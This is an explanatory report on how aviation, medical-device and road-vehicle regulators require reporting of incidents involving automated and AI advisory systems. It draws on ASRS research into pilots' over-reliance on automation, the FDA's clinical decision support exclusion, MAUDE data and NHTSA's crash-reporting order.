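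German accident investigators found that, before the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the controller had noticed the conflict too late and the Tupolev's crew had continued to descend against the collision avoidance system's advisory. They also found that the international rules, national rules and manufacturer's instructions for the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew therefore had no consistent rule on whether to follow the system or the controller. ICAO later revised its procedures so that pilots follow a resolution advisory even when a controller has told them to do the opposite.

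In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while its collision-avoidance system advised a climb. The violent avoiding manoeuvre injured about 100 people. The event was reported and investigated, but Japanese investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the collision at Überlingen, and pilots worldwide learned the lesson too late to help prevent that accident.

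Überlingen also complicates the idea that a human check makes machine advice safer. The controller had less accurate information than the machine, and the crew made the fatal error of following the controller instead. An inquiry looking only for automation bias would have found none. If a similar encounter ended in a near miss, both the American and European entries would cover it, because neither requires the crew to have followed the machine's advice.

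### Where AI fits

None of these lists mentions AI. The entries that describe events do not need to, because a loss of separation, for example, is reportable whether a controller's own plan, conventional software or a trained model led to it. The regulators' work on AI has mostly concerned how to approve a system before anyone uses it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI applications by how they divide work between person and machine. Level 1 is assistance, which at Level 1A means augmenting what a person can perceive or analyse, for example by picking out an aircraft in a camera image, and at Level 1B means helping the person make a decision or choose an action. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, in which the system can also carry out decisions and actions. At Level 2A it does so under the person's direction and oversight, and at Level 2B the two work more as partners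 and adjust to each other. Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the system decides and acts with little or no human supervision.

An AI system that recommends an action and leaves the decision to the controller belongs at EASA's Level 1B. The levels describe who has authority, and EASA assesses the severity of a possible failure separately. Bad advice about a conflict between aircraft can lead to a collision at Level 1B as well as at Level 3.

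In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI (NPA 2025-07), with comments open until February 2026. The proposal sets out technical specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, including material on assurance, human factors and ethics. It is meant to match the requirements of the EU's AI Act, which leaves most of the detail for certified aviation products to aviation law. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management.

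These rules cover how systems are built and approved, so the duty to report what happens in service still comes from Regulation 376/2014 and its lists. But the rules could make reports more useful. Under EASA's 2024 guidance for machine learning applications, developers should provide a way to record enough operational data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interaction with the user. Resolution advisories are easy to investigate because their output is recorded, and a controller's tool that met this objective would have a similar record.

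The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap favours working within the existing aviation safety framework and introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation, and warns against describing AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with people and organisations. It does not create a category of reportable AI incident. The FAA could not add one to part 830, because that is an NTSB rule.

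### Testing the lists on a controller's AI tool

Suppose a European control centre introduces a trained model that predicts conflicts between aircraft and proposes solutions. It warns a controller that two airliners will come too close in six minutes and recommends that one descend 2,000 feet. The model has given too little weight to a third aircraft climbing from below.

If the controller accepts the suggestion and the descending airliner comes closer to the third aircraft than the rules allow, the event must be reported as an infringement of separation minima. If the aircraft come closer still and a collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, the pilots and the controller must report that too. The lists work well here, and the duty to report arises even if nobody knows that the model was wrong.

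If the controller sees the third aircraft and rejects the suggestion, no separation is lost. The entry that fits best is then "missing or significantly incorrect, corrupted, inadequate or misleading information from any support service". The Commission's examples of support services include weather services, navigation databases, charts and manuals, but not decision-support software. They are only examples, though, and a bad conflict solution is misleading in the ordinary sense of the word. However, the entry appears under the heading of degraded or lost services, and a service is arguably neither when the model performs as its designers specified. The event must also represent a possible significant risk, and a controller who spotted the problem at once may reasonably doubt that it did.

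In practice, controllers would probably report very few of the suggestions they reject. A busy controller might reject dozens in a shift, most of them safe but inconvenient, and reporting each one would overwhelm the people who read the reports. The regulation requires organisations to run voluntary reporting systems for events that the mandatory system may miss. A suggestion that was dangerous but easy to spot would most likely be reported there, if at all.

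The model might also make an omission error by failing to predict a conflict. If the controller notices the conflict in time, the failure is arguably reportable because the entry on support services includes the word "missing", though the same doubts apply. If the controller does not notice and the aircraft get too close, the loss of separation is reportable, so the error becomes visible even though the controller received no advice to question.

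A controller's misreading of a tool is less well covered than the misreading of a cockpit display. The flight operations list has a specific entry on misinterpreted automation and flight deck information. The list for air navigation services has an entry on misinterpreted communications but none on misread displays. A controller's misreading therefore falls under the general entry on human performance, which applies only if the mistake contributed, or could have contributed, to an accident or serious incident.

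Route suggestions are also difficult because the harm appears later and somewhere else. If the model recommends a shortcut and the aircraft flies into severe turbulence an hour later, the captain must report the turbulence. The captain knows only that a controller offered a more direct route, so has no reason to mention a model. The controller may never hear about the turbulence. The authority receives an accurate report of a weather event, but nobody connects it with the recommendation unless an analyst compares the report with the control centre's logs.

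European databases have no mandatory field for whether a machine made a recommendation or whether the person followed it. They must record when and where an event happened, its type, a narrative and a risk classification. For events involving air navigation, they must also record whether air traffic management contributed and which service was affected. A careful reporter can mention the recommendation and the response to it in the narrative, but an analyst who wanted every case in which controllers accepted a bad recommendation would have to search the free text, and would miss the cases where reporters hadn't mentioned it.

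Designers have a broader reporting duty for equipment in the aircraft. They must report any failure, defect "or other occurrence" related to an approved product or part that has led or may lead to an unsafe condition. "Other occurrence" could cover an AI adviser that has no fault but gives dangerous recommendations, if it is part of the aircraft's approved design. This duty does not cover the control centre's tool on the ground.

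The same tool in an American control centre would rarely fall under part 830, since the rule's reporting duty applies to aircraft operators. If the bad solution led to a resolution advisory that averted a substantial risk of collision, the airline would have to notify the NTSB, probably without knowing that software was involved. The FAA's internal orders require its controllers to report losses of separation, so the agency would also learn of those. A dangerous suggestion that a controller caught in time would not trigger the immediate-notification rule.

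The lists could include AI recommendations that would have caused a loss of separation if the controller had accepted them. Listing every AI recommendation would not work as well as listing resolution advisories, because the controller's tool may produce hundreds of suggestions a day, its users are free to reject them, and a poor one may cause anything from a short delay to a collision. Software could check each logged suggestion against the aircraft's recorded tracks and flag the dangerous ones, so reporting would not depend on a controller noticing the error.

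## What do confidential aviation reports reveal about reliance on automation?

A controller who rejects a dangerous suggestion from a planning tool may have no legal duty to report it, but can describe it voluntarily to a confidential scheme. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs in the United States. Researchers have searched its reports for automation problems since the 1990s and have found many accounts of pilots who trusted a machine too much or misunderstood what it was doing, though the reports do not show how often this happens.

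### The near miss before TWA 514

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance while flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain.

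According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing such details to pilots elsewhere. *Secret is safe*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that United had reported the event and that the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA asked NASA to run the reporting system because NASA neither enforced aviation rules nor investigated accidents. Pilots could describe their mistakes to NASA without admitting them to the agency that might suspend their licences. The FAA agreed to pay for the system, and NASA opened it on 15 April 1976.

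NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots filed just over half of those, and controllers filed 266.

### From the reporter to the database

Analysts with experience in the relevant branch of aviation read each report. If something is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter, and NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) has a box for whether the analyst attempted or completed this "callback". The analyst has to call before NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter, because after that nobody can ask for more details, such as what else was on the screen. NASA replaces the airport with "ZZZ", for example, and returns the date-stamped part of the form that carries the reporter's name.

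The analysts code the event, and NASA puts the most pertinent reports in a public database with the reporters' own narratives. If a report points to a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. According to its *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify or validate the reports, so an alert is a request to investigate a possible problem.

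People who file reports get some protection in return. A federal rule bars the FAA from using a NASA report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Under a separate FAA policy, a person who breaks an aviation rule can avoid a fine or licence suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, though the FAA can still record the violation. To qualify, the person must have filed the report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

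Filing a report would probably protect a pilot from a penalty for straying from an assigned altitude after following a faulty display. If the pilot notices the fault in time and breaks no rule, there is no penalty to avoid, so the only reason to file is to warn others.

### British and airline programmes

Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness* describes how the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, proposed mandatory incident reporting in 1972. Britain's confidential scheme, CHIRP, followed ten years later. An independent charity runs it, on a much smaller scale than ASRS. CHIRP's staff discuss each case with the reporter and approach the airline or the regulator only with the reporter's consent. A board of aviation specialists reviews cases with names removed, and CHIRP publishes a selection. Reporting to CHIRP does not earn a waiver of penalties,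 so reporters have less to gain personally than those who write to NASA.

American airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), in which employees report to their employer. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report. The committee can interview the pilot and gather other information, so its file may contain a better explanation of an event than a report filed only with NASA. *A Review of Selected Aviation Human Factors Taxonomies* notes that ASAPs, like ASRS, encourage pilots to report their own errors by offering limited immunity, but that each is specific to one carrier. Smaller operators, however, can share a programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* states that its programme received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events that year.

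An ASAP is well placed to investigate machine advice because the airline has access to the aircraft, its recorded data and the crew. However, other airlines may never see the findings, which was the problem in 1974.

### What researchers found in the reports

Most of the automation in this research controls the aircraft or guides it along a programmed route, so much of it is not advisory. But pilots, like people who use advisory systems, have to notice when a machine that is usually right has gone wrong.

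*Flight Deck Automation* (1994) sorted ASRS reports into four groups: automation failures, programming errors, distraction caused by programming, and mismanagement or confusion. Only the first group covers equipment failures. *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring* found that in 46 of 200 reports, pilots had inadequately monitored automation they had set themselves, for example after selecting a wrong altitude.

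Hemant Bhana, writing in AeroSafety World (2010), looked for complacency, in which a pilot trusts the automation too much and stops supervising it properly. Bhana sorted more than 560 reports from 1999 to 2009 into four kinds. In the first three, pilots failed to notice a change after a distraction, did not cross-check what they had programmed, or did not monitor what the aircraft was doing. The fourth was over-reliance, which included continuing to follow wrong steering cues from the flight director even though other instruments contradicted them. The flight director is an advisory system when the pilot is flying by hand, and following its wrong cues is a commission error.

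Bhana then asked about 270 pilots at one US airline how often they made various checks. 89% said they nearly always compared the programmed route with the flight plan or clearance, which the airline's manual told each pilot to do independently. Only 20% said they nearly always checked the automation's mode after an interruption, and the manual gave little guidance on this. Bhana concludes that clear written procedures reduce complacency. That is plausible, but the pilots were describing their own diligence, and the two checks may differ in other ways. Still, the survey covered flights on which nothing went wrong, and incident reports rarely cover those.

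*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined 558 airline reports from 2012 and found 234 in which the automation did something the pilots did not expect. In 64% of these cases, the aircraft's speed or position changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often change their instructions and pilots have to reprogram the route.

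Trippe and Mauro could identify the trigger in 213 cases. Pilots' actions were the trigger in 66% of these and a technical system in 24%, although the reports rarely gave enough information to confirm that a component had failed. In about half of the cases that pilots triggered, they were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. Often the automation did exactly what the pilots had programmed it to do, so a duty to report malfunctions would not have covered those cases.

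### The 2013 working group

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) brought together regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots and researchers to advise the FAA on flight path management systems. These include the autopilot, the flight director and the flight management system (the computer into which pilots enter their route). The group compared ASRS reports with several other kinds of evidence.

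| Source | Amount | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports, 2001–2007 | 734 | Pilots explain what they intended and why | Untrained observers write from memory about events they chose to report |
| Accident investigations | 26 | Investigators combine several kinds of evidence | The crew often cannot explain their decisions |
| Major incident investigations | 20 | Some show how pilots prevented an accident | There are few of them |
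| Observations of ordinary flights | 9,155 flights | Trained observers see errors that have no consequences | The crew know that someone is watching |

It also interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. It received some summary data from ASAPs but did not have access to a broad set of the individual reports.

The group concluded that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter of the accidents. In more than half, investigators had found pilots "out of the control loop", meaning unprepared to take over when necessary. The group attributed over-reliance partly to the equipment's reliability and partly to airline policies that favour its use. Some pilots also lacked confidence in their manual flying and were more comfortable leaving a difficult situation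 to the automation.

Mode confusion had persisted since a 1996 FAA study identified it as a problem. Pilots had selected the wrong mode in about seven of the 26 accidents (27%). The automation can also change modes without a direct command from the pilot, so some airlines required pilots to call out every change. The observers found that correct callouts and cross-checks did not always prevent confusion, and that the crews who avoided it had worked out beforehand what the automation would do.

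The observers also found that a failure to cross-check rarely affected the aircraft's path, because the information was nearly always right. Pilots under time pressure could therefore skip a laborious check, usually without consequences. One airline called the resulting attitude a "lack of suspicion" and was trying to train its pilots to be more suspicious. Pilots have little reason to write to NASA about a skipped check that had no effect, so this habit would be hard to detect from voluntary reports alone.

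The group's work on "information automation", which calculates, manages and presents information for the crew, is the closest to AI advice. In December 2005, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 ran off the runway at Chicago Midway. The pilots had used a laptop to calculate their landing distance and were not fully aware of the assumptions behind its answer. The NTSB later recommended that such devices clearly display their critical assumptions. Airlines also told the group that pilots seemed to lose their feel for a correct number when they no longer calculated it themselves. The same could happen to physicians if a machine calculated every dose for them.

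### Where AI advice would go on the form

The April 2024 version of the ASRS coding form has no entry for AI, over-reliance or complacency, although Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) described complacency as an ASRS coding item in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*. The form's list of human factors has broader entries such as confusion, workload, situational awareness and human-machine interface.

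The form does have some places to record machine advice. An analyst can name "Software and Automation" as a contributing factor or as the primary problem. The analyst can also classify a component's problem as a failure, a malfunction, improper operation or a design problem. "Design problem" would suit a working system that gave bad advice. Other entries record whether the flight crew overrode the automation or "Complied with Automation / Advisory".

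The compliance entry does not record whether the advice was right. It applies both to a pilot who correctly obeyed a resolution advisory and to one who followed a misleading flight director, so a researcher would have to read the narratives to tell the two cases apart. For controllers, the form lists results such as issuing a new clearance or separating traffic, but it has no entry for accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation. An analyst coding a report about the conflict-prediction tool would have to use the general entries.

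Adding a field may not be enough. OGHFA's *Using “Positive” Human Factors Data*, part of a human factors guide for aircraft operators, discusses a coding scheme that already has fields for collision avoidance alerts and crew reactions, but analysts do not use these fields often.

Language models could help by reading the narratives directly. The 2013 working group found this very labour-intensive for people and said it required expertise in both analysis and flying. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to automate the work, including software that answers questions about ASRS reports and software that identifies an incident's main cause from the narrative. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses language models to build hazard scenarios from the reports.

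A similar model could search the whole database for cases in which a machine gave advice, classify the advice as right or wrong, and record what the person did. That would avoid some of the gaps in the form. It would not help when a narrative never mentions the recommendation, and the model might then make a plausible guess. Researchers would need to check a sample of its coding against the original reports, but they could not ask the reporters what they meant.

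### What the reports cannot count

To calculate how often pilots follow wrong advice, a researcher needs to know how often they receive it, including the times they reject it. ASRS does not collect this information. If NASA received 30 reports about an AI planning tool, the tool might have made ten thousand recommendations or ten million.

*The Effect of Automation on the Frequency of Task Prioritization Errors* (Wilson and Funk, 1998) compared two samples of 210 ASRS reports to study how automation affects the way pilots manage their tasks. This method can show that an error makes up a larger share of the reports from one kind of cockpit, but not that it happens on a larger share of flights.

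The reporters also select themselves. AOPA notes that some file out of concern for safety and others to gain immunity. Those seeking immunity probably report more events such as altitude and course deviations, which break a rule and which a controller may already have seen. Controllers filed only 3% of the February 2026 reports, but they also have their own voluntary programme. NASA also selects which reports enter the public database.

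Errors that nobody notices do not appear in the reports. In Trippe and Mauro's sample, controllers noticed 63% of the course deviations before the pilots did. Without a controller watching on radar, those pilots might never have known they had something to report. A physician who accepts a wrong dose usually has nobody monitoring the decision in this way.

The Air Charter Safety Foundation described the fall in its reports in 2025 as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, but also planned to check whether people had grown tired of reporting. The figures fit both explanations. Its later *ACSF ASAP MID YEAR SAFETY REVIEW* (2026) concluded that the data could be used to identify where risk was concentrated but not yet to measure how much the risk had changed.

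The defence of voluntary schemes is that they exist to find hazards. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) gives the aims of ASRS as identifying deficiencies in the national airspace system and providing data for improving it. A single report can be enough to reveal a hazard. The United crew's near miss was worth telling every airline about in 1974, whether it was the only one or one of fifty. NASA also says ASRS contributed to the origins of the collision avoidance system that airliners now carry.

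A report about an AI adviser could be just as useful if it described a situation where the advice was dangerous and explained why the advice had looked reasonable.

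## How do medicine, road transport and nuclear power treat harmful advice?

In the United States, hospitals and device makers must report a death or serious injury if a medical device may have contributed to it, even when the user made the mistake. The rule would cover cases in which a physician followed a wrong recommendation from software, but only if the software is legally a medical device. Much of the software that advises clinicians is not, partly on the assumption that clinicians can check its advice.

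Road and nuclear regulators list the events that must be reported, as civil aviation regulators do. American carmakers must report certain crashes involving cars that partly or fully drive themselves, but not crashes involving systems that only warn the driver. Nuclear plants must report listed events whatever the cause, so bad advice triggers a report only if it leads to one of them.

### The American device-reporting rule

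The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, collects reports under part 803 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). The rule applies to manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities", which include hospitals and nursing homes but not physicians' offices. Doctors and nurses can report to the FDA voluntarily but have no duty to do so.

The main test for reporting is whether a device "caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The definition, which LegalFix reproduces, covers any device that "was or may have been a factor", so nobody has to prove the connection first. A device can be a factor through malfunction, inadequate design, poor labelling or user error, among other reasons. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent such damage.

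A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the device manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA after learning of the event from any source. This falls to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Manufacturers, but not hospitals, must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

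Suppose the dosing system in the blood thinner case is a device. The patient's brain bleed is a serious injury, and the hospital would have to report it in all three versions. The failed laboratory link was a malfunction, the model's poor training was arguably inadequate design, and the misread dose was user error.

The rule requires much less reporting of near misses. If a pharmacist cancels the order in time, the hospital has no duty to report. The manufacturer would have to report the failed laboratory link if it heard about it, but probably not the working model's bad recommendation or the misread screen, because Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet specifications or otherwise perform as intended.

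Even after an injury, reporting depends on someone suspecting that the software contributed. The rule allows a hospital or manufacturer not to report an event if a person qualified to make a medical judgment reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute. A risk manager who regards the order as the physician's own decision could reach that conclusion in good faith, though the words "may have been a factor" favour reporting. Filing a report is not an admission of fault, but part 803 has no equivalent of the European aviation rule that stops employers penalising staff for what they report.

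### When advice is not a device

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some "clinical decision support" from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exclusion, explains the four conditions that a software function must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
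- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

Part 803 covers only devices, so it does not apply to software that meets all four conditions. If such software contributes to a patient's death, neither the hospital nor the developer has to report the software's role to the FDA.

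The agency's examples of software that can qualify for the exclusion include programs that warn of dangerous drug combinations, using approved drug labelling or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. If such a program fails to flag a combination, an injury from the resulting omission error may fall outside device reporting. Software that advises patients or their carers does not qualify.

There is a reasonable case for leaving some software out. A program that finds the right guideline for a patient with pneumonia does much the same job as a reference book, which no one reports to the FDA. Treating every reminder and order template as a device would cost developers a lot and might leave clinicians with fewer useful tools. The case is weaker for a trained model that estimates risks or recommends treatment, because a clinician cannot look up its answer as they could a guideline.

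### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The statutory conditions stayed the same, and lawyers disagree about how much the revision matters. Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that it was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley likewise calls the updates incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

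The revision relaxed the FDA's policy on software that gives a single answer. The FDA reads the condition about recommendations as covering lists of options, so software that produces one specific diagnosis or treatment does not meet it. Under the new policy, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic, and one that assigns patients with chronic back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgeon.

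Such a program is still legally a device, so Part 803 applies to it, and a cautious hospital might still report an injury. But the FDA has announced that it does not plan to enforce the law, so a developer faces little risk if it doesn't report an injury. The policy also covers output that recommends a specific action, which people are more inclined to follow because automation bias tends to increase with such recommendations.

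The FDA also moved urgency into the condition on independent review, because a clinician making an urgent decision may have no time to examine the basis for a recommendation. In the transcript of a March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials explained that software is still a device if it detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, or if it predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. They added that some other 24-hour predictions might not make software a device, and that use in an intensive care unit does not by itself determine whether it is one.

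AI appears in the guidance only as one of several methods that a developer might have to describe. At the briefing, an official confirmed that software using a large language model may meet the review condition if it gives the clinician enough information to review the basis for its recommendations.

### Being able to check and actually checking

The review condition depends on what the developer intends and provides, but clinicians may not behave as the developer intends. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, which data they used and how well it performed in studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant patient information and flag missing or unexpected data.

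If the laboratory link had failed in the dosing case, a flag for missing data could have prevented the injury by showing the physician that the latest kidney result was absent. The general descriptions are less likely to help. A physician on a night shift will not read a summary of a validation study before each order, and experiments have found that explanations do not reliably stop people from following wrong advice.

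The FDA's guidance discusses automation bias and states that the bias grows in urgent situations because people have less time to consider other information. It cites only a 2004 conference paper for this claim, and the experimental evidence on time pressure is mixed. A lack of time is a good sign that a clinician cannot check the software, but a clinician who has enough time might still not check it.

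Under the exclusion, an injury may not be reportable if the clinician could have checked the software's advice, even if they didn't. A nurse may have only minutes to respond to a sepsis alert, and because that software is a device, an injury linked to it is reportable. But if a physician has an hour to check a recommended dose and accepts it without looking, a resulting injury may not be. Congress excluded this software partly because clinicians can review its advice, but the exclusion removes one of the few records that might show whether they do.

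Usability tests could supply some of the missing evidence. The FDA may ask for them if it doubts that software meets the review condition, but an official said at the briefing that the agency has no specific recommendations on what such tests should show. Developers could usefully plant errors in the software's advice, as experimenters do, and count how many the clinicians catch. Clinicians might miss many of them even if the software showed every source for its recommendations.

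The government can bring excluded software back under device law if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, and then issues an order after notice and public comment. Mandatory reports would be an obvious source of evidence for such a finding, but developers of excluded software do not have to file them.

It is hard to say whether the FDA would regulate the dosing system as a device. A kidney test result in a patient's record is ordinary medical information, and the order probably left time for a review. If the system shows the kidney result and the dosing guideline it applied, the FDA might choose not to enforce the device rules. If it gives a dose with no basis that a physician could follow, it is a device. Two hospitals could therefore see the same injury from the same wrong dose, and only the one whose system didn't show its basis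 would have an enforceable duty to report it.

Other channels may still record the injury. About half of US states require hospitals to report certain serious events, which often include deaths or serious injuries from medication errors. A 2005 federal law also lets hospitals share reports confidentially with patient safety organisations, which analyse them for lessons. These schemes apply whether or not the software counts as a device, but a report of a wrong dose may not mention that software recommended it.

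### Indirect harm in European law

The European Union has no equivalent exclusion for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is generally a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat individual patients. That same year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case brought by Snitem, a French industry group. It held that software which checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device even though it does not act on the body, whereas American law may exclude such software.

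European manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents to national authorities, a process known as vigilance. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat. Under official guidance, indirect harm can result from a medical decision based on information from the device, so a delayed diagnosis or an unsuitable treatment can count even though the software did not act on the patient directly.

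The words "might have led" also cover near misses. European law counts a use error as an incident if it results from the device's ergonomic features, such as a confusing display. If the pharmacist had caught the double dose and the misreading was due to the screen, the manufacturer would probably have to report it in Europe, but would not have to in the United States.

Bad advice from a working model is harder to classify as an incident in Europe too. The regulation defines an incident mainly as a malfunction, a deterioration in performance, a use error of this kind or inadequate information from the manufacturer. Bad advice from a model that makes no more errors than its manufacturer predicted may not fit any of these.

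The EU's separate regulation on laboratory tests and related software is clearer. Its definition of an incident includes any harm that follows from a medical decision based on the device's information or results. But manufacturers do not have to report each expected wrong result if their documents already state how often such results occur. Instead, they must watch for a significant increase and report the trend. This keeps thousands of predictable errors out of the reporting system, but harm to a patient from one of them may be reported only as part of a trend.

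Manufacturers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. EU law only encourages clinicians to report, although some countries, including Germany, require it. The EU's AI Act adds its own reporting duty, which overlaps with device law.

### AI devices in the FDA's database

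The FDA publishes reports about devices in a database called MAUDE. Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched it for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 (*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025).

| Type of event | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 857 | 90.9% |
| Injury | 84 | 8.9% |
| Death | 2 | 0.2% |

For devices without AI, malfunctions made up only 77% of reports. Two products accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes from laboratory cultures, and most of the reports about it concerned misidentified organisms. The other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app, and the main complaint was wrong readings. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with its own breakdown, in which the four most reported product types made up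 82%.

Both products give people information on which to base a decision, so a wrong result could lead to a wrong treatment, but the reports seldom show whether it did. Babic and colleagues could not tell from them how dangerous the misidentified microbes had been, or whether the AI was responsible. Neither of the two reports classified as deaths indicated that the glucose monitor had contributed.

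All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked the date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices in general, the figures were 90%, 22% and 13%. These details matter for machine advice because a model can perform well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Babic and colleagues argue that such problems do not fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction. A reporter who has to choose between malfunction, injury and death has no category for a model that works as designed but does not suit the patients it is used on.

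There is some evidence that how people use these devices matters as much as faults in them. Correia and colleagues, whose related work Babic and colleagues cite, examined reports from 2015 to 2021 and found that user errors and how people applied the devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them by August 2024, half within about 15 months of authorisation. The researchers combined MAUDE reports with European field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about corrective action. The most common problem was usage, which affected 12 of the recalled devices and meant that people had not used the device as its manufacturer expected. Software problems affected 11 devices, and output problems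 affected 10.

Manufacturers had recalled 39% of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, compared with about 5% of all the devices. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with a usage problem had roughly three times the risk of recall, but the estimate was very uncertain (hazard ratio 3.33, 95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71). The "usage" code also does not distinguish clinicians who trusted a wrong result from those who set the equipment up badly.

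Neither source had a matching report or notice for 826 of the devices. These devices could be safe, little used, or causing errors that nobody has noticed. The databases cannot show which, because they do not record how often people use each device. Ren and colleagues found 179 separate European notices, concerning only 39 devices. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that MAUDE cannot establish how common any type of event is, since many events probably go unreported. A product may also have many reports because its manufacturer is unusually conscientious about reporting.

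Both studies began with devices that the FDA had authorised, so they could not measure harm from software that the Cures Act excludes. A low count in MAUDE is therefore no evidence that the exclusion is safe.

### Cars that drive and cars that warn

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It uses the engineering profession's scale of driving automation. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system can control both while the driver stays fully engaged. At Levels 3 to 5, the car does all the driving, at least in some circumstances.

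The order requires reports about Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5. A company must report a crash within five days of hearing about it if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash had one of these results:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing, if the car had a Level 3 to 5 system.

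Companies must also send monthly reports of many less serious crashes involving Levels 3 to 5. The duty applies to the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named (106 in May 2026), not to drivers. A company that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

This trigger avoids several of the difficulties in medicine. The system only has to have been engaged shortly before the crash, so nobody has to decide whether it malfunctioned or contributed. The company must report even an unverified allegation. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, so it is not advisory, but it depends on a person to supervise it. The order therefore covers crashes in which the driver trusted the system too much as well as those in which the system failed. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the 30-second window allows for handovers between car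 and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control.

The order does not cover systems that only warn, because they are below Level 1. Suppose a driver changes lanes because the blind-spot light is off, and hits a motorcyclist the sensor missed. The order does not require a report of this omission error. If the driver had switched off a Level 2 system 20 seconds before the crash, the manufacturer would have to report the crash, even if that system did not contribute to it.

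NHTSA may still hear about the blind-spot light in other ways. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety defects they find and send it certain early-warning data, and drivers can complain to it directly. But a manufacturer may not consider a sensor defective if it misses a few motorcycles and otherwise meets its specification.

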